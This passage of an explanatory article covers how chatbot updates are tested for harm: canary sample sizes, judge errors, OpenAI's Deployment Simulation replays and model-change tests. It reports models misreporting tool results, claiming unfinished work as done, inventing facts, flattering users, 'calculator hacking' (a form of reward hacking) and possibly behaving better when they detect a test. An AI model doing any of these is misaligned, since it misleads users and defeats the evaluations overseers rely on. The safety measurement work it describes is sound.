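| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of the people counted would have been in distress anyway.

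To get these estimates, OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad replies, and outside clinicians reviewed the guides. A detection system then flagged conversations. OpenAI did not publish the sample size or the system's accuracy, and it warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. Wrongly flagging 1% of healthy users would have produced a figure well above 0.07%, so the system must have been very accurate or OpenAI must have corrected for its mistakes.

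Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 replies from different models, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Clinicians find it hard to judge a person's state from text, too. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinical raters read 185 reports of harm that people had linked to chatbots. In 71% of cases, they agreed on whether the person had delusions. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

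OpenAI reported that its October 3 update to GPT-5 produced fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines than the August 15 version. In real traffic, such replies became about 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and in those about suicide or self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. On offline tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for mental health and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies.

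The clinicians found the smallest improvement. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) had already reported that GPT-5 reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction would leave about a quarter of GPT-4o's rate of poor replies, but the clinicians found 61% of that rate remaining in mental health conversations. The gap may exist because the clinicians rated especially hard cases, or because OpenAI's automated judges graded more leniently than they did.

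The other two comparisons also have weaknesses. OpenAI built the new offline tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which gives any new model an advantage. The figures from real traffic seem to compare one period with another, and OpenAI was adding other safeguards at the same time. A canary with a simultaneous control group would have separated the new model's effect from the effect of those safeguards.

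### The sample-size formula

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and counts the share in each group who show a sign of harm. A standard formula gives the approximate number of users it needs in each group:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- **n** is the number of users in each group.
- **p₁** and **p₂** are the rates of harm with the old and new versions.
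- **a** depends on the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe. For 5%, counting differences in either direction, a is 1.96.
- **b** depends on the statistical power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 80%, b is 0.84.

With these settings, (a + b)² is about 7.85. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 users in each group. Rarer harms need far more:

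| Old rate | New rate | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 0.15% | 0.30% | 15,700 |
| 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 |

In the second row, the company would expect only about 24 cases in the control and 47 in the canary, though each has more than 15,000 people. The third row needs 18 times as many users because the rise is only a fifth as large. Even with that many users, the company would miss one such increase in five, because the test has 80% power.

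The formula assumes observations are independent, so the company has to count people rather than messages. One person in crisis may send hundreds of messages in a week, and a few such people could make a harmless version look dangerous.

A company might care more about how the chatbot responds to distress than about how many users are distressed. Suppose the old version replies badly to 10% of users with suicidal intentions and the new one to 20%. About 200 such users in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But if only 0.15% of users have suicidal intentions, each group would need about 130,000 users to include that many.

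### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the company recognizes every case correctly. In practice, it would probably use a model judge to label the conversations. Two figures describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag.

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the true rate doubles from 0.15% to 0.30%. The share of users it flags is:

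sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

This gives flag rates of 1.13% for the old version and 1.27% for the new one. The harm has doubled, but the number of flags has risen by only 12%. The company now needs about 104,000 users in each group instead of 15,700. In groups of that size, the judge would flag about 140 real cases in the control and 280 in the canary, along with about 1,040 false alarms in each.

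Catching more of the real cases would help only a little. With perfect sensitivity, the company would still need about 86,000 users per group. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut the number to about 26,000, because most of the noise comes from false alarms.

Some judges have reached roughly this level of accuracy on real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026) tested a model judge on conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Clinicians who didn't know the judge's answers read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in six. The judge flagged all six, but it also flagged five of the other 594 (a specificity of 99.2%), so only six of its 11 flags were correct. If the true rate had been 0.15% instead of 1%, a judge with the same accuracy would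 have been right about one flag in seven.

A detector can be less accurate on messages from a new source. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a crisis detector made by Verily, a health technology company. Its specificity was 99.2% on simulated messages Verily had created, but 85.9% on messages from an outside dataset. At 85.9%, a company would need about 1.2 million users in each group to detect the doubling. Ordinary traffic would probably require fewer, because the outside dataset was about suicide and self-harm, where harmless messages are harder to recognize.

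False flags also add up if the judge reads each message separately. At 99% specificity, a healthy user who sends 50 messages has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the mistakes are independent. A company can reduce this by having the judge read whole conversations, or by requiring a second check before counting a user as a case.

### Finding no cases at all

Finding no harmful cases in a small test is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a company that examines n independent conversations and finds no harmful cases can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 conversations without a case, the rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

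The rule of three comes from the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. This chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. If a fault affected 0.07% of conversations, a sample of 3,000 would contain no cases about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 conversations with no cases.

Stamatis and colleagues applied this rule to their 600 conversations. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six where clinicians saw a risk, so the team calculated that it failed to do so in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only those six conversations tested whether Ash would respond properly, so its failure rate among people who needed help could still have been as high as 39%. Their wider audit of 20,000 conversations is more reassuring, because Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80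 clinician-confirmed cases that a separate safety classifier had missed.

### Large companies and small ones

A service with 800 million weekly users has 8 million people in a 1% canary. With an equally large control group and a perfect judge, it could detect a relative rise of less than 4% in a harm that affects 0.15% of users. With the imperfect judge in the example, it would need about 2.5 million users per group to detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%, well below the 8 million available. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users as of December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

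For the largest companies, then, the harder limits are the judge's errors, cost, privacy and time. OpenAI had plenty of users during the problems with GPT-4o in 2025, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Judging every message can be expensive. If each of 5 million users sends 50 messages and a judgment costs a tenth of a cent per message, one comparison costs $250,000. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a system in which a cheaper detector picks out suspicious replies and the model judge reads only those, which cut the number of judgments by about 97%. But the researchers checked only flagged replies, so they couldn't estimate how many cases the system missed or how common the harms were. A company could estimate both by also judging a random sample of the replies the detector passed.

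Human review is slower still and more intrusive. In a canary of 8 million people, the judge in the example would flag about 91,000 users. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 190 people a full working week. A company could check a random sample of the flags instead, but its staff would still read some of the most private conversations on the service. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews.

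A small company also has too few users. If it has 50,000 weekly users, a 1% canary contains 500 people and will probably include no more than one or two cases of a harm that affects 0.15% of users. Even if the company gives the new version to half of its users, it could detect a doubling of that rate only with a nearly perfect judge. A specialized service may need fewer users because the harm is more common among them. If the harm affects 1% of users, about 2,300 people in each group are enough to detect a doubling.

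### Harm that builds over weeks

More users can't make up for a trial that ends too early. Eight million people using a chatbot for three days and 400,000 people using it for 60 days both add up to 24 million days of use, but only the second group can show what happens after a month.

The reports that Morrin and colleagues studied suggest that some harms develop slowly. In the reports that gave these figures, people had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months and had symptoms for a median of four months. These were unverified accounts from people who wanted to report harm, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The 12-month figure also covers all of a person's chatbot use, so the harm may have started long before the end of that period.

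A short canary is less informative about long-lasting problems, even if the new version starts causing harm immediately. Suppose 0.15% of users have an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot at any time, each case lasts 120 days, and new cases normally replace those that end. If an update doubles the rate of new cases, the number of affected users rises by only 2.5% after three days, because nearly all of them became attached before the update. After 30 days, it has risen by 25%.

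With a perfect judge, the company would need about 17 million users in each group to detect the three-day rise, but only about 188,000 to detect the 30-day one. A 1% canary on a service with 800 million users would include 8 million people, more than enough to detect the 30-day rise but too few to detect the three-day one. The company could look only for new cases, but it would need records of each person's earlier conversations to identify them.

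Some problems develop within a single long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. Other problems become clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes, kept for a limited time, that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk situations. A canary that tracked slow harm would similarly have to link a person's conversations over weeks, which makes the privacy problem worse.

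In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the affirming chatbot's effects appeared at different speeds. Its effect on where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted, but their feeling of being understood grew over time, faster than with the neutral version. A one-week trial might therefore catch some changes in attitude and miss others.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports on the month-long OpenAI and MIT study that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes. After the first week, average emotional dependence was low, at 1.45 on a five-point scale. But participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all night.

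GPT-4o's April 2025 update reached all users too quickly for any of this to show. A company that doesn't want to delay every release for months could keep a small random group on the old version after everyone else has moved on. This would not prevent the first harms, but comparing the two groups could reveal a harm that develops slowly. The company would have to keep the old version running, and each later update would make it harder to tell which change caused the harm.

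### Checking often and measuring many things

A longer trial gives engineers more chances to look at the results, and each look is another chance for a false alarm. If two versions are equally safe, a single test at a planned time, using the 5% significance level, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If engineers instead test the accumulated data ten times at regular intervals and stop at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%.

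*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix engineers were repeatedly checking canary tests designed to be checked only once. The researchers replaced these with sequential tests, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often anyone checks. In one canary, the new method detected a drop in successful video starts after about 11 seconds. In another, it detected an increase in loading time after about 65 seconds. The old method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

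Netflix could act so quickly because viewers press play constantly and a failure shows at once. Sequential tests don't make rare or slow harms appear sooner, and they need more data for the same precision. By Lindon and colleagues' formulas, the margin of error with 10,000 observations is about twice as wide as in a one-time test, so matching the one-time test's precision takes roughly four times as much data. A company that plans in advance to check the data only a few times can use other methods that need much less extra data.

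Measuring many harms also adds false alarms, just as checking many subjects does. A company with 20 metrics can compensate by dividing the 5% among them and testing each at the 0.25% level. This nearly doubles the number of users required. With the imperfect judge, detecting an increase from 0.15% to 0.30% would take about 199,000 users in each group instead of 104,000.

A company can avoid much of this increase in sample size by choosing a few serious harms before the trial and applying the strict test only to them. It can still look at everything else, but should treat an unexpected rise as a reason to read conversations or run a second trial before deciding to roll back.

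## Replaying past conversations before release: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In a canary release of any size, some users receive the new model's answers before anyone can count the bad ones. Replay testing avoids this because engineers feed past conversations to the new model and examine its answers without showing them to users. OpenAI introduced a version called Deployment Simulation in June 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives an overview, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests in full.

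### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Engineers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
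4. Engineers add any important discoveries to their list of known faults, settle the model judge's instructions for each fault, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, engineers run the same judge on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose the man asked about his brother-in-law's restaurant last month. The new model receives his message and the accounts he pasted in, and writes its own advice. The man never sees this advice, but a judge can check whether it mentions the three years of losses.

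Like a canary, a replay tests the model on real user messages. Traffic teeing does this too, but it copies requests as they arrive, while a replay uses stored conversations. Engineers can therefore run a replay before connecting the model to the live service and repeat it after every fix. They can also give the old and new models the same messages, whereas in a canary the two versions serve different users.

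Models also have trouble telling a replay from ordinary use, which matters because a model might behave better when it detects a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

OpenAI removed identifying details automatically and used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If the man had attached his accounts instead of pasting them in, his question would not have been in the sample. People may also prefer temporary chats for their most private problems, so the sample could underrepresent the conversations where bad advice does the most harm.

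### How close the forecasts came

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The team counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate, unsafe help with self-harm, and encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly ways of misleading the user, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work.

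OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Half of the forecasts were at least that close, but some were much further off. A forecast of 15 could therefore easily come from a model that is no worse than a predecessor with a rate of 10.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some impressive successes and some bad misses. These are a few of the rates that Williams and colleagues published, per 100,000 answers:

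| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some faults are always far more common than others. Someone who assumed only that invented facts would remain more common than extremism would also have gotten a fairly high correlation.

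For a release decision, it matters more whether a fault will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, on nine types of harmful content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the existing test in seven. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no bad answers from any model and so couldn't predict a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the existing test nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

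An even simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 faults but no better overall. It did better on eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But that comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least 1.5-fold for all of those faults, and engineers can't know before a release which faults will change that much.

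The team registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and replaced those predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows the April forecasts for GPT-5.4. The March forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

Many of the largest errors seem to have occurred because the simulation ran the model slightly differently from the live service. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, some rates still differed from those in the live service. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the mismatch came from the software that generated the answers, which they have since fixed, so later forecasts may be better.

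This kind of mismatch could also hide faults that come from outside the model. A replay on test machines could have missed ChatGPT's garbled replies in 2024, which occurred only in certain GPU configurations. Replaying the text of a Claude Code session would not have recreated the idle hour that triggered the caching bug.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI had not been tracking. The model sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

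The audit was retrospective, although OpenAI writes at one point that the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the fault in time. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common fault. The result is still encouraging because the new model showed the fault even in conversations that an older model had begun, so engineers didn't need past examples of calculator hacking to find it.

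The simulation was much worse at predicting how common the fault would be in a later model. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The real rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, so an engineer who relied on the forecast would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly gone.

### Sycophancy was not on the list

None of the 20 categories was sycophancy. The closest was probably emotional reliance. The simulation forecast a slightly lower rate than GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. For answers that encouraged delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, GPT-5.2's rate was 3.5 per 100,000, the forecast was 3.1, and the real rate was 5.2. In both categories, comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have suggested a small improvement, but the new model did worse.

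A replay would still have had a good chance of exposing the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it was common and appeared in single answers. Before the A/B test, OpenAI could have given GG and HH the same few thousand messages and had a judge count how often each gave unwarranted praise. OpenAI notes that the technique could measure any property of a model in use, not only the 20 faults it tracked.

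But someone still has to decide which behaviors to count, and OpenAI was not yet counting sycophancy at the time. The automated audit might have flagged the flattery anyway, but it might also have classified it as good service.

OpenAI says it has already used the simulations to inform mitigations and release decisions, but it gives no example of a release it delayed or stopped because of them.

### What one answer leaves out

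The replay ends after the new model's answer, so no user reacts to that answer. Users' approval therefore can't make flattery look like an improvement, as it did in OpenAI's A/B test. But users can't complain either, and complaints have exposed faults that companies' metrics missed.

The chatbot's earlier replies in each replayed conversation also come from the old model. By the tenth message of a real conversation, a more flattering model would have its own flattery as context, but in a replay it has the old model's more measured replies. Faults that build up in long conversations, as Bing's did, could therefore look rarer than they are.

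The evidence on this is fairly reassuring. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the large errors came more from the mismatch with the live service than from starting with GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own. But these models are closely related, and a bigger change in behavior could have a bigger effect. A new product has no past conversations to replay, and a new feature may attract requests that past conversations don't contain.

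People also change how they use the same model over time. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and its successor, although edits to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. A canary release has an advantage here because its control group uses the service at the same time as the group that gets the new model.

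Coding agents are even harder to replay, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that engineers want to predict, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions by its own employees. At first, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

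Replaying past conversations cannot reliably detect very rare faults. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault appears once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

Searching for unknown faults requires even more cases. For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release and found no new kind of misbehavior. With that many, the team could be confident of noticing only faults that occurred at least once in about 35,000 answers, assuming the audit would recognize any fault that appeared ten times. On a service that produces a billion answers a day, a fault half as common would still affect about 14,000 of them. Engineers could replay more of the riskiest conversations and then correct for the oversampling, but only if they know which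 conversations are risky.

The model judge's errors affect replays as well as live tests. They are particularly hard to notice here because OpenAI used the same judge for the forecasts and the real conversations. If the judge missed half of the cases in both, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly even though both were half the true rate.

### Replaying old public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

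Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five of the company's models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of 19 faults, which again did not include sycophancy, with the rates in real use. The replay reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in the live service, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

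Across three models in the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. For a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 24 or about 4 per 100,000. Forecasts from WildChat were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given fault, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts can suggest which faults deserve a closer look, but they aren't accurate enough to establish whether an update made a chatbot worse.

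The errors were much larger for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misreporting finished work, probably because WildChat contains little agentic use. WildChat is also a poor source for studying faults that emerge after an hour of conversation, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge answers from 15 models made by four companies, without giving it a list of faults to look for. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

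### Testing the chatbot that people use

OpenAI generated its WildChat answers with its full safety systems in place. Outsiders usually test a model through its API, the interface for programmers, and the chatbot on the website may behave differently.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues measured this difference in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They took 14 scenarios from SpiralBench, an existing test in which a second model plays a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. They ran each scenario for 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both on the website and through the API, for 56 conversations in all. On the website, research assistants had to copy every message by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for behaviors such as pushing back, suggesting outside help, flattering the user and reinforcing delusions.

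GPT-4o's score for bad behavior, which combined how often it occurred and how strong it was, was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website. GPT-4o also suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website than through the API, but the difference was smaller. Testing only the API would therefore have greatly exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-5 was still better on the website, where its score was about a third of GPT-4o's, although it flattered the user nearly once per reply.

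The two models also differed in when they suggested outside help. On the website, they did so about equally often overall, so a count that ignored each reply's position would not have shown the difference. GPT-4o suggested help most around the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 suggested it more toward the end, when the simulated user was deeper in trouble.

The API results also changed over time. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good on SpiralBench. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint (the address to which programmers send requests) in early October, they found about ten times as much good behavior as bad. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the testing method is less likely to have caused the reversal. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 on October 3 to respond better to people in distress,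 which may explain it. The endpoint's name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", also suggested that the model behind it would change.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations. The graders agreed only moderately, and the simulated user may not have resembled real people in crisis. But the reversal is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and it means an audit from August could have been badly out of date by October.

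### A changed model is not necessarily a worse one

Outsiders can check cheaply whether a model has changed since an audit. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as a trusted copy of a model and a company's API. Because a model's answers vary anyway, the test measures whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source:

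distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each similarity is the average number of positions at which two answers match. If answers from the same source match in 30 positions and answers from different sources match in 25, the distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 25 = 10. The distance should be close to zero for identical models. Researchers can estimate how large a distance chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time.

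The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, when it used an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, the team used it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published.

But the distance was only a rough guide to quality. On programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in how much two versions differed in accuracy. In one comparison, both versions nearly always failed, but their answers were far apart because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

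A more sensitive test can reveal even less about behavior. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. This can detect a single step of additional training, but it doesn't show whether the model flatters people. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though they acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the machines that run it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) likewise tests only whether a model's parameters have changed.

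Some changes may hardly affect the answers. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied a code that one of OpenAI's older APIs returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. They collected 69,600 of these codes over two months. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which developers treat as fixed, returned 129 different ones. Yet Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in that version's output between June and December 2025. The studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that an auditor who treated every new code as a new model would raise many false alarms.

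A change test on ChatGPT would probably have raised an alarm when OpenAI released HH and again when OpenAI withdrew it. It would also have raised one for every update that improved the chatbot. The test is therefore much more useful for changes that aren't meant to affect the answers, such as the optimization that garbled ChatGPT's replies in 2024.

For other updates, someone has to decide which differences matter. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that businesses write down what they need from a model, test each kind of risk separately, and review any update that falls short before adopting it. In their trial of 25 prompts, several Claude models handled database and login code consistently but differed in how they produced JSON, a strict data format. One function passed every test one day and failed one of them the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced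 change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so it could have been chance.

A program can check whether JSON is valid, but the business would have to agree on what good advice looks like before it could check advice about investing in a relative's restaurant.
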